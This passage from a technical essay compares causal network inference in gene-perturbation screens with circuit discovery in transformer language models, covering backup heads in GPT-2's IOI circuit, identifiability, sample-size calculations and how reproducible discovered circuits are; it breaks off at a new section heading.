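Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit after they had identified the Name Movers and knocked them out. As MacLeod and colleagues point out, those experiments showed that some interaction existed without measuring it. A search with no prior knowledge could borrow the design of Kuzmin and colleagues, who first removed some genes and then screened others in the weakened strain. For heads, it would go like this:

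1. Score all 144 heads by denoising, and rank them.
2. Ablate the top head and measure the effect of ablating each remaining head as well. Repeat with the top two heads ablated, then the top three, and so on up to ten.
3. Compare these effects with the effects in the intact model. Flag heads that contribute much more once others are gone and that end up helping the right answer.

This takes about 1,700 runs per prompt pair, a sixth of the number needed for all pairs.

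Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that this search would work. It would remove Name Movers 9.9 and 9.6 first, because they had the two highest denoising scores. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 both contributed much more once all three Name Movers were removed. Head 10.2 is in the same layer as the third Name Mover, 10.0, and cannot be affected by removing it, so removing 9.9 and 9.6 should reveal most of the change. Head 11.2 can be affected by removing any of the three, so its change might not appear until 10.0 is removed too. The search would not flag the published backups 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, whose contributions hardly changed.

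The test should flag a head only if it ends up helping, because a negative head can also seem to gain by doing less harm, as head 10.7 did when head 8.6 was removed. As a control, one could remove the same number of random heads from the same layers and count how many heads pass the test by chance.

The other strategies look less promising here. Testing only pairs of heads that each have a large effect on their own would miss head 10.2, whose effect of 0.05 is far below any reasonable threshold. A complete map of pairs might miss it as well. The change in a head's contribution when three others are removed is the sum of three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. If the remaining Name Movers compensate for the loss of any one of them, the pairwise interactions could all be small, as with duplicated genes in yeast. Clustering by interaction profile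 would then fail too, because a backup head would show almost no interactions and be grouped with heads that do nothing.

ProxySPEX could capture the higher-order terms, but masking half of all 144 heads would destroy the behaviour. It would have to mask heads in a few layers at a time, as Butler and colleagues did. The last three layers of GPT-2 small contain 36 heads, including all the Name Movers and their backups. At the largest number of runs per component that Butler and colleagues used in their main tests, these layers would need about 1,500 runs per prompt. Random masks would remove all three Name Movers in an eighth of those runs, so the backups' effects could appear many times. A researcher who did not know which layers to test would have to repeat this for all ten groups of three adjacent layers. That would take about 15,000 runs per prompt and would still miss interactions between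 heads in layers further apart.

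## From measured effects to wiring, and what the data can determine

Even a complete table of effects and interactions does not show how the parts are wired. Geneticists have to infer direct effects from the total effects in a Perturb-seq table, and sometimes the data fit several wiring diagrams equally well.

### Direct effects in a chain of three genes

Suppose gene A regulates B, and B regulates C. Raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5, and raising B by one unit raises C by 0.8 (invented numbers). Raising A by one unit therefore raises C by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although A has no direct effect on C. A screen that perturbs each gene in turn would produce this table:

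| Perturbed gene | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing an edge for every effect of one gene on another would give three edges, one of them false.

Let R be this table and G the table of direct effects. If effects are linear and there are no feedback loops, each total effect is a sum over routes of every length:

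R = I + G + G² + … = (I − G)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and G² holds the effects along routes of two edges. Rearranging gives

G = I − R⁻¹.

In the example, this recovers the edges of 0.5 and 0.8 and gives zero for A to C. For that entry, the calculation reduces to

g(A, C) = r(A, C) − r(A, B) × r(B, C) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.

If noise made the screen measure A's effect on C as 0.5, the same formula would give a false edge of 0.1. Feedback can make such errors larger. If B also affects A, one has to divide the result by 1 − r(A, B) × r(B, A). With total effects of 0.9 in each direction, the divisor is 0.19, so an error in the numerator grows about fivefold.

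If the screen perturbs A and C but not B, the data cannot determine how much of A's effect on C is direct and how much goes through B. The effects of A on B and C are still 0.5 and 0.4, but they fit any direct effect d of A on C and any effect w of B on C for which d + 0.5w = 0.4. The chain fits (d = 0, w = 0.8), and so does a graph in which A regulates C directly and B has no effect on C (d = 0.4, w = 0). Leaving B out of the table altogether gives an edge of 0.4 from A to C. That edge correctly predicts the effect of perturbing A, but it is direct only in the sense that no other gene in the table lies between them.

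### Inferring a network of 788 genes

Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, built a method called inspre (inverse sparse regression) on this inversion. They use a version of the formula that allows for feedback, which rescales each column of R⁻¹ so that its diagonal entry is 1. The measured table R̂ is noisy and may have no inverse at all, so inspre looks for two tables U and V that minimise

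½ ‖W ∘ (R̂ − U)‖² + λ Σ |Vᵢⱼ|, with VU = I.

U is a cleaned-up version of the measured effects, and V is its inverse. The weights W multiply the errors entry by entry so that uncertain measurements count less. The second term is a LASSO penalty on the off-diagonal entries of V, which reflects the assumption that most genes do not regulate one another directly.

In simulated networks of 50 genes with feedback loops and hidden common causes, inspre did much better than the other methods tested. When both the edges and the perturbations were weak, it missed many true edges, though most of the edges it reported were correct.

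Brown and colleagues then applied inspre to 788 genes from the Replogle data on K562 cells. They found 131,155 significant total effects at a false discovery rate of 5%, about a fifth of all possible effects. The fitted graph had only 10,423 edges. For gene pairs with a significant effect, the shortest path between the genes explained a median of 10.8% of the total effect. For 4,183 pairs it explained more than 100%, which means other paths partly cancelled it. If the graph is right, tracing only the shortest path between two genes usually misses most of the effect of one on the other.

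The graph is hard to check because nobody knows the true network. The evidence for it is indirect. For example, genes that were central in the graph tended to have more known protein interactions. The number of edges also depends on λ and on a cut-off for small effects. Although inspre can handle feedback, Brown and colleagues constrained this graph to be approximately free of loops because the fitting then converged better.

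The journal version, *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025), describes the network as small-world and scale-free, meaning that short paths link most genes and a few hubs have many edges. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) applies a different method to the Replogle screens. The method samples many graphs that could explain the data to estimate the uncertainty of each edge.

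### Graphs that the same data cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data may fit several graphs. Without perturbations, for instance, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all predict that A and C are correlated, and that the correlation vanishes among cells with the same level of B. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. *A Primer on Learning in Bayesian Networks for Computational Biology* explains that knockouts can help tell them apart.

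How much a perturbation reveals depends on which gene it targets:

| True graph | Perturbing A changes | Perturbing B changes |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B and C | C |
| A ← B ← C | Nothing else | A |
| A ← B → C | Nothing else | A and C |

Perturbing B distinguishes all three graphs, but perturbing A only distinguishes the first from the other two. Those two then form an interventional equivalence class, a set of graphs that a given collection of experiments cannot tell apart, no matter how much data is collected. *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (2017) presents a method that searches for such classes. It applied the method to early Perturb-seq data with eight gene deletions, but checked the result against a reference network that came from the same data.

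### How many experiments determine a graph

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to narrow the possible graphs to one. An experiment here means randomising some of the variables, which cuts every edge into them, and observing the rest. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough.

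The proof works with pairs. Randomising exactly one member of a pair shows whether it directly affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether an edge connects them, but not always which way it points. Randomising both shows nothing about the pair. Each pair therefore needs either one experiment of each informative kind or two that randomise its members in turn. For four variables, three experiments do this:

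1. Randomise variables 1 and 2.
2. Randomise variables 1 and 3.
3. Randomise nothing.

Together, experiments 1 and 2 separate every pair of variables, and experiment 3 shows which pairs have an edge. Doubling the number of variables requires only one more experiment.

The saving is smaller if an experiment can randomise at most k variables, with k below N/2. The number needed is then

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k.

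For 1,024 variables, this means 1,023 experiments with one variable at a time, 511 with up to four, and 11 with no limit.

By the same formula, 14 experiments would be enough for the 9,866 genes in the main Replogle screen, but no real screen could approach that number. The theorem assumes no feedback, no hidden common causes and no bias in how the sample was selected, and cells violate at least the first two assumptions. It also assumes that the researcher knows exactly which variables are independent of which, so each "experiment" is an unlimited dataset in which about half the genes vary independently. Eberhardt and colleagues also point out that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its expression. For variables with hidden common causes, they conjecture that N experiments on one variable each, or 2 log₂ N experiments on several at once, are always enough.

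### When the variables are hidden

*Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) warns that hidden cell states can influence many genes at once and so create false links between them. These states do not bias the estimated total effects if guides are assigned at random, so that a cell's state does not affect which guide it receives. This is one reason inspre starts from total effects.

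It is harder to recover wiring when each measurement is a mixture of several hidden variables. Suppose the hidden variables z are linear combinations of independent inputs e, so that z = Te, where T contains the total effects among them. The researcher sees only x = Hz, where H is an unknown mixing matrix. Then

x = HTe.

A perturbation that only adds to one of the inputs changes e but not H or T, so the data depend only on the product HT. A model with no edges between the hidden variables and HT as its mixing matrix would fit equally well, so more data of this kind would not help determine whether such edges exist.

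A perturbation that also cuts the edges into a hidden variable gives more information, because it changes T. In the linear case, under mild conditions, one such perturbation per hidden variable is enough to recover the mixing and the wiring, apart from the order and scale of the variables.

Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Diffusions for Single-Cell Perturbation Modeling*, deal with a milder case, in which each gene has its own hidden expression level and the measurements are noisy readings of it. They model the levels x as changing over time according to

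dx = f(x) dt + σ dW,

where f describes how genes regulate one another and σ dW is random fluctuation. A neural network represents f. Sequencing captures a cell only once, so they assume that the population has settled into a steady state, which allows them to fit f without following cells over time.

They then extract direct effects from the fitted model with a procedure called CLIPR. Suppose f is linear, with direct effects M, and a perturbation adds a constant push v. The model settles at a new average state, a distance l from the old one, where regulation balances the push. This means that v = −Ml. With the pushes from all perturbations as the columns of V and the distances as the columns of L,

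M = −VL⁺,

where L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, a substitute for the inverse that always exists. CLIPR thus also depends on inverting a table of total responses.

Lorch and colleagues prove that CLIPR identifies the direct effects if f is linear. If f is nonlinear, CLIPR gives a linear approximation. The proof covers only extracting effects from the fitted model, which may not have learned the cell's real wiring. The steady-state assumption may also fail for some perturbations. For example, Replogle and colleagues sequenced cells eight days after infection, when cells that had lost an essential gene may still have been deteriorating.

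### What a known graph settles

In a neural network, most of these problems disappear at the level of heads and MLP layers. The code gives the graph, and path patching measures direct effects without inverting anything. If A, B and C were components wired as in the example, corrupting only the direct signal from A to C would leave C unchanged, showing that A's effect on C is entirely indirect. Because components interact, the size of a direct effect can still depend on the other components' activations.

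Running inspre on a 144-by-144 table of effects between heads would be a poor substitute for path patching. Inspre assumes that effects are linear and needs one number per component, but a head in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers at every token position. And because the table leaves out the MLP layers, a route between heads through an MLP layer would look like a direct edge, just as a route through B did when B was missing. The exercise could still be a useful test of inspre, because its estimates could be compared with the direct effects measured by path patching.

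Learned features raise the problem of hidden variables again. A sparse autoencoder models activations x as a mixture of features z, and both the features and the mixing must be inferred. It usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so even a known mixing matrix would have no ordinary inverse. Training selects a solution under the assumption that few features are active at once. Researchers can intervene on any direction in a network, but they must first decide which directions are features, and a wrong choice would perturb a mixture of features.

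*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem, in which many models fit the same data, underspecification, and recommends restricting which explanations are allowed. One such restriction is to assume sparsity, but this leads to the right features only if the assumption is true of the network. Finding features that seem meaningful is weak evidence that it is true, because such features also appear in random transformers. Bayat Makou and colleagues say it is an open question whether circuits made of features are any more unique than circuits made of heads.

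### Many explanations for one small network

Knowing the whole graph also doesn't determine which part of it explains a behaviour. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained tiny MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tried two common strategies for explaining them.

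One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues searched each network's subgraphs for circuits that reproduced its outputs without error, then tried to interpret each one as a series of logic gates. They found several such circuits, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The standard test is to patch the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In one study, several different algorithms scored a perfect 1, and the same algorithm could score 1 in several different activation subspaces. Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary of the study notes that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically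 with the size of the network.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. XOR can be computed as "a or b, and not both". If one hidden neuron is active when both inputs are true, a researcher can read its high value as "true" and call it an AND gate, or read its low value as "true" and call it a NAND gate. Both names describe the same behavior. Ambiguity between two algorithms that compute different intermediate values is more serious, because the algorithms can imply different results when someone changes the network.

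Redundancy also produces multiple circuits, since a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate. Circuits that keep different inputs can be equally accurate, but none of them describes the full mechanism.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for what makes a network ambiguous, again in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so they may not be an easy remedy.

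### Two circuits for IOI with almost nothing in common

Toy networks may be unusual, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative explanations in GPT-2 on the IOI task. They searched for "sheaves", their term for circuits that still perform the task when every other edge is set to zero. Their method learns which edges to keep, using an objective that rewards accuracy, sparsity and finding a sheaf whose removal breaks the task. After finding one sheaf, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

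Two of the resulting sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, yet each gave the right name on every test prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several mechanisms for the same task and that, unlike backup heads, all of them are active in normal operation.

The sheaves clearly show that high accuracy and sparsity do not identify a unique circuit. They are weaker evidence that the intact model runs two separate mechanisms. Removing the first sheaf leaves 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, but the remaining model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second sheaf, or other edges in the model interfere with it. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

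The search itself may create some of the alternatives. Choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep is a form of training, and it can assemble a working subnetwork that the full model does not use in that way. In the most extreme result, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a sheaf for IOI with only three edges, and could still find good sheaves after ruling out any one of the three. A path from the input through a Duplicate Token Head, an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover Head to the output has four edges, so the three-edge sheaf must choose the name in some other way, perhaps by a shortcut that works only when everything else is zero.

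### Many subsets, perhaps one mechanism

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that required identifying the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often changed the model's preferred answer to the first-step answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba", whereas patching 12 random neurons never did.

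Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had initially preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results.

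Simple addition could explain this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the group can be split into three separate sets that each change it. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. An additive model fit the subsets' effects in Yavuz's data fairly well, with a typical R² of 0.84 to 0.90. Separate subsets that produce the same change may therefore be parts of one distributed mechanism.

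Bayat Makou and colleagues come to a similar view of whole circuits. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The circuits had different edges, and repeated searches on similar words also gave different circuits, a sign of instability. To test whether the differences mattered, they added the edges found for only one word group to the edges shared by all groups. These extra edges helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as the group they came from. In the four larger models, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

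They also checked that their method could detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six models, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This check makes the main result more convincing, though it covers only simple tasks and does not rule out small differences.

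By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found in a functional test that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, though it accepts the argument of Méloux and colleagues that explanations need not be unique. Researchers therefore can't assume either that different circuits for a behaviour are different mechanisms or that they are versions of the same one.

### Asking a question with one answer

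*The Dead Salmons* uses the term overdetermination for cases where several causes are each sufficient. It recommends more targeted interventions, and treats explanations as models to be judged by how well they predict and control a network, not by whether they find the one true algorithm. This is reasonable, but it concedes more than necessary for circuits. Many subsets of edges may be enough to perform IOI, but cutting a given edge in the intact model, on a given prompt and with a given replacement value, has exactly one effect. The ambiguity comes from compressing all those effects into a single small circuit.

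For IOI, a researcher could therefore publish the measured effect of every edge and present any circuit as one sufficient subset. Repeating the search with a penalty on overlap would show how different the alternatives can be. The most informative next experiments would be those for which the alternative circuits predict different results. For example, a researcher could cut the edges found in only one of the two sheaves, leave the rest of the model intact, and measure whether the logit difference falls, then do the same for the other sheaf. If it falls for only one sheaf, the model relies more on that sheaf, even though both have perfect accuracy in isolation. If it falls for neither, each may be compensating for the other, and testing this would require cutting both sets of edges together.

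## How much data a circuit needs and whether it replicates

Two searches can return different circuits even when only one explanation fits the model, because each search uses a limited sample of prompts. Geneticists can calculate in advance how large a sample a screen needs. Circuit researchers rarely do this, and the circuits they find often change when someone repeats the search with new prompts or different settings.

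### Planning the size of a screen

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. When power is low, failing to find a link between two genes says little about whether one regulates the other. Niu and colleagues built PerturbPlan to calculate power before an experiment starts. The user enters:

- expression data from similar cells, which show how strongly each gene is expressed and how much it varies
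- the smallest change in expression worth detecting, the share of tested pairs likely to change by at least that much, and how much guides for the same target differ in strength
- the planned numbers of cells, targets and guides, the average number of guides per cell, and how deeply to sequence each cell
- the false discovery rate, the pairs to test and the choice of control cells

PerturbPlan predicts the distribution of the test statistic for each pair of perturbation and gene. It then estimates the p-value threshold that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would set, and averages the power over all pairs. Because it uses a formula instead of simulations, it can compare 1,000 designs in about a second, whereas simulating them would take 3.8 months of processor time. It can therefore search for the cheapest design that reaches a given power, such as 80%, or for the smallest change detectable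 on a fixed budget.

Niu and colleagues recommend calculating power from the smallest change of interest rather than a typical one. In tests on subsamples of real screens, the observed power then met or exceeded the predicted power. Predictions based on the median change were closer, but some were too high.

They also calculated the power of three published screens in K562 cells to detect a 25% change in expression. It was 0.79 for a screen of about 600 stretches of regulatory DNA, 0.62 for a screen of about 6,000, and 0.24 for the Replogle screen. The Replogle screen had less power mainly because it had about 200 cells per target, while the other two had about 1,000. Redesigning it to detect a 20% change with 80% power would take 13.9 million cells and cost about $1.7 million, compared with 43,000 cells and $5,600 for the smallest of the three.

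### How many prompts an edge needs

In a circuit search, prompts take the place of cells. Sequencing depth has no counterpart, since the score for each prompt can be exact. Suppose an edge has a mean score μ over all possible prompts and a standard deviation σ. The average over n independent prompts then has a standard error of σ/√n. A test detects the edge if this average is more than z_α standard errors from zero. For that to happen with the desired power, the true mean has to lie a further z_power standard errors beyond the threshold:

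|μ| = (z_α + z_power) × σ/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_power)² × CV²,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ/|μ|. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so n is about 7.85 × CV². A Bonferroni correction for 32,491 edges raises z_α to about 4.81 and the multiplier to about 31.9.

| CV of the edge's score | Prompts for one test | Prompts with the Bonferroni correction |
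|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 785 | 3,190 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low in practice, because the formula treats σ as known and a handful of prompts is too few to estimate it. But the table shows that strong, consistent edges need few prompts, and that correcting for thousands of tests only about quadruples the number needed.

Since almost every edge has some effect, however, the search has to decide whether the effect exceeds a cutoff δ. What matters then is the distance from the cutoff:

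n = (z_α + z_power)² × σ²/(|μ| − δ)².

In an invented example where the cutoff is 0.05 and every edge has a CV of 0.5, an edge with a mean score of 0.20 needs about 4 prompts by this formula, one with a mean of 0.06 needs about 71, and one with a mean of 0.051 needs about 5,100. A search that keeps the top 1,000 edges also has a cutoff, which is the score of the 1,000th edge. However many prompts are used, some edges will probably be too close to the cutoff to tell which side they are on, and they will enter and leave the circuit from one sample to the next.

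Bayat Makou and colleagues found this pattern in their circuits for common and rare words when they ranked the edges by a separate measure, the EAP-IG score. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one group of words typically ranked outside the cutoff, at 1.1 to 3.3 times its value. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, that would be places 1,100 to 3,300. Edges selected for every group typically ranked well inside the cutoff, at 0.39 to 0.50 times its value.

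### How much circuits change between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured the CV of edge scores in GPT-2 small. It was often near 0.5 for exact scores but often above 1 for EAP scores, which have added error from the gradient estimate. By the formula above, doubling the CV quadruples the number of prompts needed.

If an edge's score has a CV of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of its mean over 1,000 independent prompts is only 1.6% of the mean, so a CV of 0.5 is not alarming in itself. If circuits still change a lot between samples of that size, a likely reason is that edges near the cutoff move in and out of the circuit.

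To measure how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in either:

J = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.67 share about 80% of their edges.

They ran EAP-IG on three kinds of altered data. For the bootstrap, they randomly sampled prompts with replacement from the original dataset to make 100 new datasets of the same size. They also paraphrased the prompts and generated entirely new datasets. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits. The last row includes more combinations than those listed.

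| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, completing years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Average over all models and tasks | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges depend heavily on the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. It is odd that the overlaps in the first two columns differ, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the number of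 prompts. The figure of 0.561 may therefore overstate how much ordinary sampling changes a circuit.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement would meet this threshold. The threshold should also depend on circuit size, since large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits of k edges in GPT-2 small have an expected overlap of about k/(64,982 − k), which is 1.6% for 1,041 edges but 44% for 20,000. The overlap measure also counts every edge equally, so a circuit can have a low overlap even if its core is stable and only the less central edges vary between samples.

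### How much the settings matter

Search settings can change which circuit is found even when the data stay the same. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on IOI.

However, these circuits were tiny. The overlap of 0.071 is between a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six that share one edge. On IOI, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlaps show that settings can determine which few edges a search returns, but they don't show that different settings find different working mechanisms.

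A larger comparison varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small. The 330 resulting circuits were much more consistent in which edges they excluded than in which they included. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. The most common were the edges from MLP layer 10 to the output (91.5%) and from MLP layer 9 to MLP layer 10 (89.1%).

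Méloux and colleagues also varied the corruption by adding random noise to the encoding of each token, instead of writing corrupted prompts. They tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at about 0.2. The dose curves for single heads showed a similar dependence on perturbation strength. A search at one amplitude may therefore not represent the others.

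### A steadier gradient score

Some of this variation comes from the way EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect, and a better estimate can reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it takes the gradient at a series of blends between the corrupted and clean prompts. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the component's output, as if the output changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change that actually happened in that step:

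score(u → v) = Σₖ (zᵤ(k + 1) − zᵤ(k)) · ∇ᵥM(k), for k = 0 to K − 1,

where zᵤ(k) is the output of component u on blend k, and ∇ᵥM(k) is the gradient of the output measure at that blend.

Suppose a component's output rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. The gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the component changes the model's output by 2. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 1 × 1 = 1.

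Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the effect of patching each one, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong. Real networks also contain interactions between branches, which the theorem does not cover.

One study compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, the comparison used circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, with each template kept separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP therefore makes a search more repeatable, but the search can still miss the same edges every time.

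### Different templates, different circuits

CEAP does not remove the variation that comes from rewording a prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different templates, with much overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for IOI and the year task also differed between templates.

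In one example, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a singular verb to agree with "parent". The full model gave singular verbs 12 percentage points more probability than plural ones, but the circuit gave plural verbs 22 points more than singular ones. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

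These results seem to contradict those of Méloux and colleagues, who found an overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing. The difference is probably because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if the templates use different edges, but it may not describe any of them well.

Templates also limit what a larger sample can achieve. If scores differ between templates with standard deviation σ_T and between prompts within a template with standard deviation σ_P, the variance of the mean score is

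σ_T²/T + σ_P²/n

for T templates and n prompts. With invented values of 0.10 for σ_T and 0.15 for σ_P, 15 templates and 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.026. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 leaves it at 0.026, but spreading the original 1,000 over 60 templates lowers it to 0.014. The power formula above ignores this, so for a claim about IOI in general it will be too optimistic unless the prompts cover many templates.

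Wu and colleagues regard a third kind of variation as mostly harmless. A circuit can look extremely unfaithful on a single prompt because faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, which may be close to zero. They recommend summing each effect over all prompts before dividing, so that such prompts don't dominate the result.

### Do different circuits do the same thing?

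Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether circuits that differ between repeated searches also differ in what they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits with different edges usually perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its circuits were not interchangeable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the words in the prompts, using three separate samples for each group of words. In the four largest of their five models, circuits for the same group had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.59, and circuits for different groups overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 less. A circuit's accuracy changed by no more than about 2% when it was tested on another sample from the same group. Edges found for one group helped nearly as much on the other groups, which is the main evidence that the edges are interchangeable. A smaller experiment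 on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

*Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method used to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. It combined published choices of search objective, ablation, corruption, output measure and size threshold with two forms of the prompt and five random samples. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

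The study tested whether two analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the EU's AI Act. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the mechanism is spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. In the most common statement, early layers mattered most, and in the next most common, late layers did.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with one of 10,000. When the study compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the circuits found by the searches agreed more often than random circuits would, but not often enough for analysts to agree reliably.

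The study also checked whether circuits got the same prompts right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which prompts another would get right. *Explanation Multiplicity* presents this result as its answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

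The answer is weaker than it looks because some circuits were practically guessing between the two names. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across sizes. The successes of a circuit with 51% accuracy should be unrelated to those of any other circuit. But kappa was also below 0.05 at the sizes where circuits were accurate, and guessing can't explain that.

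Accurate circuits with low kappa may still work the same way, however. Two circuits could contain the same main mechanism but leave out different minor edges, and so fail on different prompts. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied may also have had unrelated errors. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%, and two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share a function, and the experiments that moved edges between groups are much better evidence.

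The two studies don't directly conflict, because one changed the prompts and the other mostly changed the method. Both could be right if a fixed search finds interchangeable versions of one circuit across prompts, while a different search objective or ablation finds a circuit for a somewhat different question. Neither study has tested the other's case. To do so, one could take equally large, accurate IOI circuits from different methods, find the edges they share, and test whether the edges specific to one method improve performance as much under the other method's ablation. One could also calculate kappa for the circuits from common and rare words. The negative result so far covers one model and one task, and a replication on Pythia-160M is planned.

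### Reporting how often each edge appears

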